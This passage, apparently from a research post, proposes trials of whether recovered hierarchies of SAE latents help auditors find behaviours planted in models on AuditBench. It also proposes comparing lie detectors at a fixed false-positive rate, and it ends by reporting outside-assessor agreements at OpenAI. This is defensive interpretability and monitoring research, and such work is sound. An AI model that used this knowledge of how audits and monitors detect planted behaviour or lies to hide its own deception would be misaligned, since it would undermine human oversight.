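- a flat list of SAE latents
- the same latents with a recovered hierarchy
- the same latents with the parents shuffled

The hierarchy would have to beat all the alternatives, including a shuffled version of itself, with the same time and computing budget. The shuffled version matters because any grouping could make a long list easier to search. Auditors shouldn't have access to the models from before the extra training, since comparing activations before and after it might reveal the planted change without any hierarchy.

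The trial would also have to be large. AuditBench's 56 models with 16 runs each give 896 runs per tool. At a success rate of about 35%, a five-point difference between two tools is only 2.2 times its standard error, even if the runs are independent. Runs on the same model tend to succeed or fail together, so the real uncertainty is greater. Adding models would therefore help more than adding runs per model.

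A second trial could test monitoring. Researchers would leave whole kinds of lie out of the training data, then compare four detectors at a false-positive rate of 0.1%: a parent latent, a family of latents from a keyword search, a family from a recovered hierarchy, and a probe. The recovered family would be useful if it caught more lies of the omitted kinds than the other detectors did.

Researchers may soon be able to run such a comparison at OpenAI. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November 2026. One of them, the interpretability company Goodfire, will place researchers inside OpenAI to analyse its models' internals, mainly to monitor and debug training runs.
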